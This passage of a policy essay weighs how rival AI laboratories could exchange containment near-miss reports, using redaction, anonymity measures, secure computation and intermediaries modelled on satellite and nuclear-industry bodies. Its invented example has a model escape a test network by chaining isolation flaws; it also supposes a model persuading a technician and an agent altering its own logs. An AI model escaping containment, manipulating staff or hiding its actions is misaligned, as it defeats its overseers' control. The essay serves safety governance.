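### The invented report, before and after

The table applies the first two techniques to the company's report.

| Field | Full report | Reduced report | What an engineer abroad loses |
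|---|---|---|---|
| Model and training stage | Unreleased, halfway through its final stage of training | Deleted | When in training to tighten containment |
| Task attempted | Breaking into a copy of a corporate network | "A security test" | Very little |
| Capability shown | Combined two unknown flaws in the isolation software | Deleted | How strong the isolation has to be |
| Safeguard that failed | Relay server for downloading software packages | Unchanged | Nothing |
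| Safeguard that held | Alarm on unusual outgoing traffic | "Network monitoring" | Which alarm to copy |
| Time to detection | Forty minutes | "Less than a day" | How fast monitoring needs to be |
| Fix applied | Relay removed, packages copied in beforehand | Unchanged | Nothing |

An engineer in Shanghai could still learn the lesson about the relay server from the reduced report and remove a relay the same afternoon. But the engineer would miss the lesson about the model, probably taking the escape for a configuration mistake and continuing to trust the isolation software. The company could make up for some of this loss by reporting the two flaws to the software's maker without mentioning that an AI model found them. The maker's patch would then protect laboratories in both countries.

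Delaying a report makes it less useful to an attacker without removing any of its content. The details of the relay need to wait only a day or so, until it is fixed, but the capability stays sensitive until the rival catches up, which might take half a year. If a laboratory abroad has a 5% chance each month of suffering the same failure, however, a six-month wait means a 26% chance that the warning comes too late (1 − 0.95⁶). It would be better to split the report, sending the part about the relay after the fix and the part about the capability months later.

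The date of a report can also identify its sender. If a report arrives in the same week that a company pauses training, analysts will guess where it came from. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for laboratories and hospitals that train a model together. The timing of each round of training can show who took part, even if nobody sees anyone else's data. Releasing reports in batches on fixed dates would help, though urgent warnings could not wait for the next batch.

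Reporting only totals removes the most detail about identity and capability. But if officials announce only that seven developers had three containment failures last quarter, engineers don't learn what to fix. A breakdown by cause is more useful, since "two of the three went through a package relay" gives the main lesson without describing any one event.

California will soon try publishing incident totals. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027. The law covers few developers and defines these incidents narrowly, so there may be too few incidents for aggregation to hide much about each one.

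Officials can obscure a small total by publishing a range, as American companies that receive secret national security orders already do. The U.S. Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* gives them the option of reporting the number of national security letters, which are demands for customer records, in bands of 1,000 starting with 0–999. Nobody can tell from the lowest band whether a company received any letters. Bands of five would have the same effect for AI near-misses. Three escapes would appear as "0 to 4", which protects the developers but gives no sign that anything went wrong.

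### Why seven developers are a small crowd

Removing a company's name protects it only if the report could have come from somebody else. Suppose seven developers take part in an exchange, and an anonymous report describes a model that broke out of a well-built test environment. If only two of the seven have a model capable of that, readers can narrow the source to those two.

Computer scientists measure this with k-anonymity. A set of records is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k − 1 others on every detail that an outsider could use to identify its subject. Here, k is the number of developers that fit the report. It is seven if the report reveals only that a participant had an escape, and two if it also reveals what the model could do. Deleting the capability field therefore helps hide the company as well as the capability.

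Removing names from records does not always make them anonymous. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts in a dataset without names by comparing it with a list of voters. Six people in his city had his date of birth, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. In an AI report, the month, the type of test and the software involved could together identify the sender in the same way.

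Two possible senders provide less anonymity than the number suggests. If one of the two capable developers runs four times as many tests as the other, an analyst would put the chance that it sent the report at 80%. The other developer knows it didn't send the report, so it can be certain who did.

A rival government may not care which company sent the report. k-anonymity hides the sender among a group of developers, but it doesn't hide what those developers have in common. If all seven developers are American, Beijing still learns that an American company has such a model. Adding two Chinese developers to the group would help only if at least one of them could plausibly have such a model too.

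### Adding noise to a total

An analyst who already knows of two escapes can learn from a published total of three that there was another. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn in this way, whatever they knew before, by adding random noise to the total. Let D and D′ be two sets of events that differ by a single event. A method of publishing is differentially private if, for every possible result r,

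P(r | D) ≤ e^ε × P(r | D′)

Here e is the mathematical constant and ε is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 0.5, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with the event as without it. An analyst who thought there was a 20% chance that a particular escape had happened could raise that estimate to 29% at most.

The usual method for a count is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its scale is the most that one event can change the count, divided by ε. One escape changes the count by one, so with ε = 0.5 the scale is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8.

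Noise of that size would hide a true quarterly count of three. The published figure would be below zero about one time in nine, and a quarter with no escapes would show three or more just as often. The same noise would make no practical difference to the nearly 12,000 aviation reports that NASA received in June 2026. An annual AI total of 12 might still be informative, but some of the events in it would be a year old.

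Protecting a whole company takes more noise than protecting one event. If a single developer had all three escapes, the factor of 1.65 would apply three times and become about 4.5. Hiding a developer that might have up to five escapes in a quarter would require noise with a standard deviation of 14. Kotevska and colleagues argue that an institution often most wants to hide its participation, strategy or capability, which protection for single records doesn't cover. They propose a stricter standard, under which everything an observer can see, including timing, must be almost equally likely whether or not a given institution took part. None of the arrangements in their worked scenario meets this standard.

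### How detailed the categories can be

In their September 2026 paper on incident reports for AI agents, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardized reports use categories instead of narrative text. Each category should be broad enough to contain a reasonable number of reports. If the categories are too fine, a rare combination can identify the sender, or the noise and suppression meant to protect the sender will hide the combination. Overly broad categories make reports of quite different events look the same.

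When there are few reports, it is hard to include enough detail to be useful without revealing who reported the failure. Four training stages, five types of task and six types of failed safeguard make 120 combinations. Twelve reports a year would leave at least 108 of them empty, and most reports would be alone in their category. Recording only the failed safeguard would put an average of two reports in each category and keep the field that engineers need most. But new kinds of failure start out rare, so a rule that suppresses rare categories would suppress the warnings that other laboratories are least likely to have had already.

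Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, are much more optimistic. They want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents. They consider anonymizing and aggregating the data "an eminently solvable engineering problem", citing aviation as proof. Their database would record the underlying model, the product version, the root cause and a short summary in plain text, which is the kind of entry that Pustozerova and colleagues would leave out. Both could be right, because anonymizing a report can conceal one of the thousands of businesses that use AI agents but not one of the few frontier developers.

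Pustozerova and colleagues warn that participants who know the rules for releasing data could also use false reports to expose a competitor through the published totals. For example, if officials publish a category once it contains five reports, a developer could file four invented ones and wait. If the category then appears, the developer learns that someone else has reported that kind of failure.

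### Computing an answer without showing the data

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to one another. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026), a University of Tartu thesis, explains the basic method with a sum in which the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 101 becomes 1.

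1. One party holds the number 25. It picks 57 and 13 at random and adds 55, so that the three pieces make 125, or 25 after wrapping around.
2. The other party holds 33 and splits it into 44, 30 and 59 in the same way.
3. Each of three servers receives one piece from each party and adds them. The servers get 1, 43 and 14.
4. An analyst adds the three results and gets 58, the correct total.

Each server sees only random-looking numbers, and all three would have to combine theirs to recover an input. Addition is quick because the servers don't have to communicate. Multiplying two secret numbers requires them to exchange messages, so complicated calculations can take much longer. The method also can't protect an input that the answer gives away. If the party with 25 saw the total of 58, it could subtract its own number and learn the other's.

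Researchers have developed this method furthest for preventing satellite collisions, a problem quite like that of rival governments. In February 2009 an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a Russian one, Cosmos 2251, leaving more than 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Telescope data had indicated that they would miss. According to Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions*, data from the instruments on either satellite would have shown that they were going to collide, but operators keep precise orbits secret for commercial and military reasons.

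Kamm and Willemson (2013) showed in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* that two operators could calculate the probability of a collision without revealing their orbits. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that needs no third party and takes a few minutes on a laptop. According to *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017), each operator enters its satellite's position, velocity and radius, and the uncertainty in the position. The operators get back only the probability of a collision.

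Adoption has been slow. Scientific American reported that the method took 90 seconds to run, compared with milliseconds for the ordinary calculation, and found nobody using it in practice. The European Space Agency has since funded ShareSat, which uses three servers and reveals only which objects are involved, the probability of a collision and the time of closest approach. ShareSat builds on an implementation published in 2015 (Valdma and Veskus, 2025, *Decade of Advancement*), and Varkel was still improving its accuracy in 2026.

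The calculation takes much longer if the parties can't trust each other to follow the protocol. In *The Final Security Frontier*, Brandon, Stillman and colleagues tested a related calculation, in which one satellite steers around another, on small computers that can tolerate the radiation in space. It took 7.38 seconds with protection only against a party that follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should. Their fastest version with protection against a party that breaks the protocol took 965 seconds, about 16 minutes, which is too slow for satellites near each other. American and Chinese laboratories would need that stronger protection, but they could easily wait 16 minutes for a quarterly comparison.

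Brandon and colleagues also reconsidered what needed to be secret, and hid only private details such as the data describing a satellite's sensors, because others can observe its position from the ground. They then found that the steering command could reveal something about those data, so they added small random errors to it. Laboratories comparing near-misses would similarly have to consider what a rival could work out from the result of the comparison.

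### Which questions two laboratories could ask

The AI question closest to the satellite one is whether two laboratories have seen the same failure pattern. Suppose their engineers agree on 200 codes for patterns such as "escape through a package relay". Each laboratory enters the codes for its own near-misses, and the computation returns only those on both lists. Scrambling the codes and comparing them openly would be unsafe, because either side could scramble all 200 codes itself and match the results against the other's list.

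This question is seriously limited because a match appears only after both laboratories have had the failure. A better question would be whether one laboratory uses a component that has already failed at the other. The American company would enter its relay server, a Chinese laboratory would enter the components of its own test environment, and only the Chinese laboratory would see the match. It would be warned in time to act, and the American company would not learn what the Chinese laboratory uses.

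Either laboratory could abuse such a system by entering codes that don't apply to it. One that entered all 200 would learn the other's entire list. A limit of ten codes a quarter would restrict a dishonest laboratory to testing 5% of the codes in that time, but an honest one with more than ten relevant components would also miss some warnings. With seven developers, the computation could return only patterns that at least three had entered, without naming them. But Kotevska and colleagues point out that in joint calculations generally, members who pool their data can subtract it from the result. Here, two developers that secretly agreed to enter the same code would learn from any match that at least one other developer had entered it.

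A laboratory might also want to know whether a rival's model would fail the same test. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that had some of what this would require. The UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) supplied biology questions, and Anthropic supplied a model. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides what it is processing and can prove which code it ran. The setup hid the model from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, and the evaluation took less than two hours.

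It was only a rehearsal, however. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and both the model and the questions were already public. Testing whether a frontier model can escape from a simulated network would be far more demanding. A Chinese laboratory would also have to trust the chip's maker with its model, and might refuse if the maker was American.

### False inputs and lost lessons

Cryptography can show that each party followed the agreed procedure, but not that the data it entered were true. The checks Hemenway and colleagues describe enforce honest behavior during the calculation, but would not catch an operator that entered a false orbit at the start. Satellite operators have good reasons to enter the right orbit, since a mistake could destroy their own satellite and others can observe roughly where it is. Neither reason applies to a laboratory that leaves an AI system's escape out of its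 report.

A laboratory could also enter false data by mistake. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs to hide what it did, and they regard the completeness of reports as an unsolved problem. A model that hid its actions well enough would not appear in any laboratory's list of near-misses, so comparing lists would not reveal it.

Even an honest report can mislead if officials remove the capability from it. Suppose the model had got out by persuading a technician to open a connection. Engineers abroad would read only that a technician had opened one, and would probably respond by retraining their staff. They would need to know that the model had persuaded the technician. Officials could send advice instead, such as "require two people to approve any outside connection during a test", but engineers who can't see the reason for a burdensome precaution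 may not follow it.

This is less of a problem when the capability is already public, because officials can cite published tests as the reason for their advice without mentioning their own near-miss. If the escape is the first evidence of a new ability, they must either reveal the ability or send a warning that engineers may misread or ignore.

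## Trusted intermediaries between parties that distrust each other

Officials who won't reveal a model's new ability to a rival might reveal it to a trusted intermediary, a body that receives reports from parties who distrust each other and passes on only what it has agreed to pass on. The intermediary could read the full account of the forty-minute escape, see that the model had found its own way out, and advise laboratories in both countries to strengthen their isolation software. Engineers might follow this advice without knowing the reason if they believed the intermediary had seen good evidence.

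### What happens to a report

Suppose the American company sends its account to an intermediary in a third country. The staff must first receive it securely, which is hard because an inbox containing reports of every frontier laboratory's weaknesses would attract spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from a car parked beside its headquarters.

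The staff then have to check that the report is genuine. A competitor could invent an escape to cause trouble, or a government could send a false report to see how the intermediary reacts. A known contact at each company could confirm reports, but the intermediary would then know who sent them, so it could handle confidential reports much better than anonymous ones.

Next, somebody has to question the company's engineers to find out whether the relay server was badly configured or the model exploited flaws that nobody knew about. The people best able to do this mostly work for developers, which can pay far more than an intermediary can. An intermediary that loses its technical staff can only forward what it receives. It could borrow engineers from companies or governments, but they would still answer to those employers.

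The staff must also decide what to release, redacting or delaying information as officials could. While they decide, a host government might ask to see the report first, or press them to withhold a warning that embarrasses a national company. The warning then has to reach every laboratory that needs it at about the same time, because a leak would tell attackers about the relay before some laboratories had removed theirs.

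Finally, the intermediary has to resist legal demands for its files. Whether it can keep a promise of confidentiality depends on the law of the place that holds them. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them confidential until the speakers died. In 2011 the American government subpoenaed some of the recordings on behalf of the British authorities, who were investigating a 1972 murder. The courts narrowed the demand but made the college hand over part of the archive.

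Destroying a report after use, as NASA does, is the best defense against subpoenas and spies. But an intermediary handling AI near-misses would need to keep enough of each report to notice when a new AI escape resembles an earlier one.

### How satellite operators share their orbits

After the 2009 collision between an American and a Russian satellite, researchers looked for ways to calculate the risk of another without revealing anyone's orbit. Satellite operators chose a simpler solution that year and founded the Space Data Association, a non-profit that sees all of its members' data.

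Members of the Space Data Association send it their satellites' orbits and planned maneuvers. According to the association's *Who are the SDA* (2026), a portal run by the technology company GMV combines these with outside sensor readings and public catalogues, then warns operators whose satellites may come too close. An alert discloses only the minimum data needed for safety. The association is open to commercial, civil and military operators.

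Operators had several reasons to hesitate, which the Space Data Association's *Data Sharing* (2024) sets out. Competitors could misuse the data, and a disclosure could expose an operator's negligence or endanger its license. Some operators worried even about sharing the names of people to call. The association's answer was a contract with every member under the law of the Isle of Man, a self-governing British dependency. Its main terms are:

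- The contract lists permitted uses, which always include flight safety, and forbids everything else.
- Nobody may pass data on without the consent of the operator that owns it.
- Members must supply timely and accurate data, including planned maneuvers.
- A member that deliberately breaks the agreement faces unlimited financial liability.
- One member can sue another directly, although each has signed a contract only with the association.

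The right to sue is especially useful because an injured operator doesn't have to persuade the association to act against one of its own members. *Non-Governmental Entity Support for Public/Private Sector Data Sharing* (Cacioni, 2024) put the membership at more than 30 public and private operators. The association said in May 2024 that nobody had ever alleged misuse. That is encouraging, though a member that quietly used a competitor's data to plan its own business would be hard to catch.

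AI companies could sign a similar contract fairly easily. Governments would find it much harder because states generally have immunity in foreign courts. They can waive it, but neither the US nor China seems likely to let an Isle of Man court decide whether its intelligence agencies had misused a report.

Links to one government could also put off others. In 2014 the association joined an American military program for exchanging data on objects in space, as Tomkins (2014) reported in *Association of satellite operators joins program for space safety*. This probably made the collision warnings more accurate, but a Chinese operator might wonder what the American military could see, whatever the contract said.

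### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no aircraft or intelligence service of its own. Governments lent it inspectors and usually kept paying them, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane over Iraq for it.

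Iraq often moved documents and equipment before the inspectors arrived. To find out how, inspectors began carrying radio scanners in 1996 and recording the radio communications of security units they suspected of hiding things. American, British and Israeli specialists helped make sense of the recordings. UNSCOM's leaders had approved this, and it served the inspections. But the same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings would also be useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

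According to American press reports in early 1999, the United States took over UNSCOM's eavesdropping in 1998, installed automatic equipment, and decided for itself how much to share with the inspectors. The Washington Post also reported that American technicians, without telling UNSCOM, had hidden listening devices in the system that relayed pictures from its monitoring cameras. American officials said the eavesdropping had supported the inspections and denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government.

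In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included some of the security units that the inspectors had studied. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and UNSCOM never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, which Iraq did not admit until November 2002.

The spying was only one cause of this collapse. Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, and the most damaging reports of the spying appeared after the bombing. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of espionage, and the spying made that accusation partly true. It also gave critics on the Security Council, including Russia and China, a strong argument for replacing UNSCOM. Later inspectors had to overcome the suspicion that they were working for Washington.

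Without the borrowed help, though, UNSCOM's inspectors would have found much less. The new commission tried to keep some of this benefit while reducing the danger. Its inspectors were UN employees, and its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade any in return.

An intermediary for near-misses would need less outside help, because it would wait for reports instead of searching for hidden weapons, and it would not have to put equipment in a rival's laboratories. Borrowed engineers would still pose a risk of spying from the start. An agreement that required automatic collection of test logs would add to that risk, since each government would suspect the other's software of collecting more than it should.

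### The candidates for AI

The table lists each candidate's current members and how the two governments would probably react. The last two columns are judgments, not official positions.

| Candidate | Members or partners | What it can do | Law that applies | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Pass safety information between members | American | Would refuse | Would accept it for companies |
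| AI information sharing and analysis center | None, because it does not yet exist | Would exchange news of threats between companies and government | American | Would refuse | Proposed it |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now renamed | Agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Test models, including unreleased ones | American | Might deal with it as an American agency | Would accept |
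| International network of government institutes | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US | Agree on methods for testing models | Each member's own | Would probably refuse while outside it | Might accept |
| Neutral state | None chosen | Whatever both governments agree | The host's | Might accept | Might accept |
| UN-linked body | Potentially all UN members | Depends on its mandate | UN immunity | Would probably accept | Would probably refuse |

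The Frontier Model Forum has the only working arrangement designed for frontier developers. Its March 2025 agreement, like the satellite operators' contract, limits how recipients may use what they learn. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards and planning for incidents, all restricted to safety and security. The agreement covers dangerous capabilities, including models acting autonomously, so the forty-minute escape would probably qualify.

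The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that exchanging security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) has helped members improve their models. Outsiders can't check this or tell what happens to a member that breaks the rules. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public.

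The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, but its *Publications* page shows no new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which relays a Bloomberg report. That use may be sensible, but it makes the Forum a poor intermediary with China and would make a Chinese company an awkward addition.

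The proposed American center would have a similar problem. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, modeled on those that banks, hospitals and other industries use to share information about cyberattacks. In February 2026 an official told Cybersecurity Dive that a draft plan was still circulating among agencies, with no timeline. The government has since set up other ways to share information about software flaws. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that President Trump assigned the job to a group of agencies that included the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for another body, an AI threat fusion center. Any of these might help American companies warn each other,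 but Beijing would be very unlikely to report its near-misses to a center that American intelligence agencies had helped to build.

American companies might hesitate as well. The Department of Homeland Security recently set up a council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure, but according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the council lacks the liability protections that let executives speak frankly in its predecessor.

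The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has much better access to frontier models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, and it can test models in classified settings. It therefore has the knowledge to question a company about an escape, and it also holds information that a rival would badly want.

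The independence of the U.S. center for AI safety is now in doubt. Officials told it to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* summarizes. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called the center "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader. A body in this position could lose its technical staff and its freedom to issue an embarrassing warning.

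China is not among the ten members of the international network listed in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network works on how to test models and has no system for receiving near-miss reports, but it could still be useful indirectly. For example, Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should explain their methods openly but withhold details that would help somebody misuse a model, and a reporting body would need a similar rule.

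A neutral state could start without these handicaps, but it can be secretly infiltrated or stop looking neutral. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. China, which suspected the company's Western ties, never bought its machines. After Switzerland adopted European sanctions against Russia in 2022, Russia refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests there. Singapore may be the most plausible host, since it has good relations with both governments and its own AI institute, but China might object that the institute belongs to a network that includes the United States and excludes China.

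A UN body would have the best protection against subpoenas, because a 1946 convention makes the UN's archives inviolable and gives it immunity from national courts. The UN already has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but it assesses research and does not collect confidential reports. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it would probably oppose letting a UN body collect near-miss reports, which are far more sensitive. Legal immunity also did not keep American listening devices out of the equipment of UNSCOM, which was a UN body too.

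### One central body or two national ones

The alternative is for each country to have its own body, which receives full reports from its companies and exchanges reduced versions with the other country's body. The two governments then don't have to find a host they both trust.

Keeping each country's full reports with its own national body also leaves fewer copies to steal. Suppose every body that holds full reports has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year. If only an American body holds the American reports, the yearly chance that spies get them from a reporting body is 5%. If a central body holds a second copy, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, assuming the breaches are independent. A breach at the central body would also expose both countries' reports.

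A central body would be better than two national bodies at finding connections between incidents. An American company might report that its model combined two flaws in the isolation software, and a Chinese company might report a strange crash in the same program. Engineers who read both reports could realize that the causes were related. Two national bodies exchanging reduced reports might each learn only that the other had seen "an isolation failure". Questions would also take longer to answer, because a Chinese engineer's question and the American company's reply would each have to pass through both bodies.

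Neither design can make a government report what it wants to hide. A central body might not know anything was missing unless it had inspection powers that neither government is likely to grant. The stronger case for a central body is therefore that it could analyze reports better, which matters less while there are few to compare.

For the United States and China, two national bodies look much more realistic. The American center's closeness to the White House would then matter less to Beijing, which would expect an American agency to answer to its government. That closeness might worry American companies more, because they would be sending full reports to an office under political pressure. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of research institutions. It would need clear authority to receive companies' reports and some assurance that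 they would not reach the intelligence services, as reports of software flaws can.

The two designs can also overlap, as in the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which works through regional centers. If two reduced AI reports looked alike, both governments could ask a few engineers from a third country to read the full versions together and say only whether the cause was the same. The engineers would keep no copies that a court could demand or a spy could steal, but they would remember what they had read.

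## How nuclear operators share safety information across borders

Nuclear plant operators, including American, Chinese and Russian companies, share safety information through their own intermediary, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO collects their reports of failures and near-misses, sends engineers from one company to inspect another's plant, and does not make the engineers' findings public. It grew out of two accidents, and engineers had seen a warning before each one.

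On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. A misleading instrument made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. They found the open valve about 20 minutes later. The reactor was running at only 9% power and wasn't damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, urged the company to send its customers new instructions. The company still hadn't done so on March 28, 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and the operators made the same mistake. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

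President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The heads of the utilities had already concluded that they could deal with regulators and improve their plants better together than separately, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. INPO circulates reports of failures, and it inspects and rates every American plant about every two years. The chief executives hear each other's ratings at a private meeting, and the insurer that the utilities jointly own considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

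This pressure has limits, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it worked only after a regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticized the plant's managers for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then condemned the company's management in writing, and the company's two top executives soon left.

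In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, found that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of reducing it. The designers told other plants but did not fix the rods, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous the effect could be. On April 26, 1986, they pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end of a test, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

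Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on May 15, 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall opened. They modeled many of its programs on those of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called its members "hostages of each other". WANO's founders reasoned that an accident anywhere would turn the public against nuclear power everywhere, so every company had a stake in how well the others ran their plants.

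### Event reports and peer reviews

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has more than 125 members, which run about 460 reactors. Every commercial nuclear operator in the world belongs to it, according to *WANO and the Commercial Nuclear Industry*, by its chief executive (Chigusa 2023).

When something goes wrong at a plant, the operator sends WANO a report, and analysts look for causes that other plants might share. According to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*, WANO responds to the most important failures and trends with recommendations that it expects every member to carry out. It also writes advisory analyses of single events and short briefing sheets for crews about to do a particular job. The next inspection team checks whether a plant has acted on the recommendations, whereas NASA has no similar check for its aviation alerts.

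In these inspections, called peer reviews, engineers from other companies watch a plant at work, often for about two weeks, and report on its strengths and the areas it needs to improve. Plants are reviewed every four years, with a follow-up visit after two, according to WANO's *Peer review*. Other teams visit company headquarters to see how decisions there affect safety, and review new plants shortly before they start up.

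WANO has completed more than 1,000 peer reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. It now also collects about 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter, such as whether the maintenance backlog is growing. An AI developer could supply similar figures without describing any model, such as the number of alarms during tests that staff decided not to act on. That number would have been useful to know about OpenAI in June 2026.

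The number of event reports is harder to find. WANO's *Year-End Highlights Report 2021* (2021) mentions updates on how many events members report, but WANO posts those updates on its members' website, so outsiders can't tell whether operators report most of their near-misses or very few.

### What confidentiality protects

In World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, a WANO representative said reviewers can be "far more aggressive and forthright" if their findings stay confidential. He contrasted this with the IAEA, which he said had to publicize its inspection teams' findings, although in practice a host government can ask the IAEA to restrict a report. His argument is plausible, since an engineer who knows that a newspaper may quote a report will probably soften it. But outsiders can't compare the two kinds of report to check whether WANO's are blunter.

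Critics object that secrecy shields bad operators. In 2024 WANO's members heard that 28 plants had a rating of 3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). People who live near those plants can't find out which ones they are. An operator can also publicize a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, announced that reviewers had found fewer areas for improvement at its floating power plant than in 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant*. The claim may well be true, but the public can't read the report to check it.

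The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports on the causes of failures, on condition that the agency did not release them without its consent. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked for the reports in 1984. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC refuse, because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material. The judges feared that forced disclosure would make companies stop volunteering information. The decision helps any company that wants to tell an agency more than the law requires, including an AI developer that has had a near-miss.

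Governments can presumably see whatever WANO shares with the companies they own, which include Rosatom, the China National Nuclear Corporation and France's EDF. WANO itself has no formal relationship with regulators at the global level, as Chigusa says, although its regional centers may talk to them. For decades it has operated on the assumption that some of its readers are states, which it can do because reports about problems such as a stuck valve are of little use to an intelligence service.

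### Chinese and Russian members

Most of WANO's work goes through regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. The July 2022 membership list in WANO's year-end report shows Chinese operators in all four. A plant often joins the center for the country that designed its reactors. The Haiyang plant, which has American-designed reactors, belongs to the Atlanta center, as do most American utilities. The company that runs the Russian-designed reactors at Tianwan belongs to Moscow, and Daya Bay, which has French reactors, belongs to Paris. So a Chinese company and American utilities already share reports of reactor near-misses through the Atlanta center.

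In June 2017 WANO's council voted unanimously for a proposal from the China National Nuclear Corporation to create a center in Shanghai. China Daily's *CNNC and WANO initiate fifth center in Shanghai* (2017) presented this as part of President Xi Jinping's call for a more active role in global governance. An office opened in November 2021. According to WANO's *Shanghai Office*, it has 68 staff and has reached the second of three stages toward becoming a full center. Nuclear Engineering International reported that members must vote again before it becomes one. Prestige seems to have been a motive for China, and it might be one in AI too.

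Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the association much more severely. On March 31, WANO's board moved Ukraine's operator, Energoatom, from the Moscow center to Paris (Interfax, *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center*, 2022). The two centers and Energoatom had agreed in October 2019, more than two years before the invasion, that Paris would take over Energoatom's reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. The closed Chernobyl plant moved to Paris in July 2022.

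Neither Russia nor Ukraine left WANO, even though cooperation between their governments broke down and Ukraine's regulator ended its nuclear safety agreements with Russia in June 2022 (World Nuclear News' *Ukraine terminates Russia nuclear agreements* (2022)). WANO's regional structure probably helped, because Ukrainian engineers could stay in the association without dealing with Moscow. The July 2022 membership list still had Finnish, Czech and Hungarian companies in the Moscow center alongside Russia's and Iran's.

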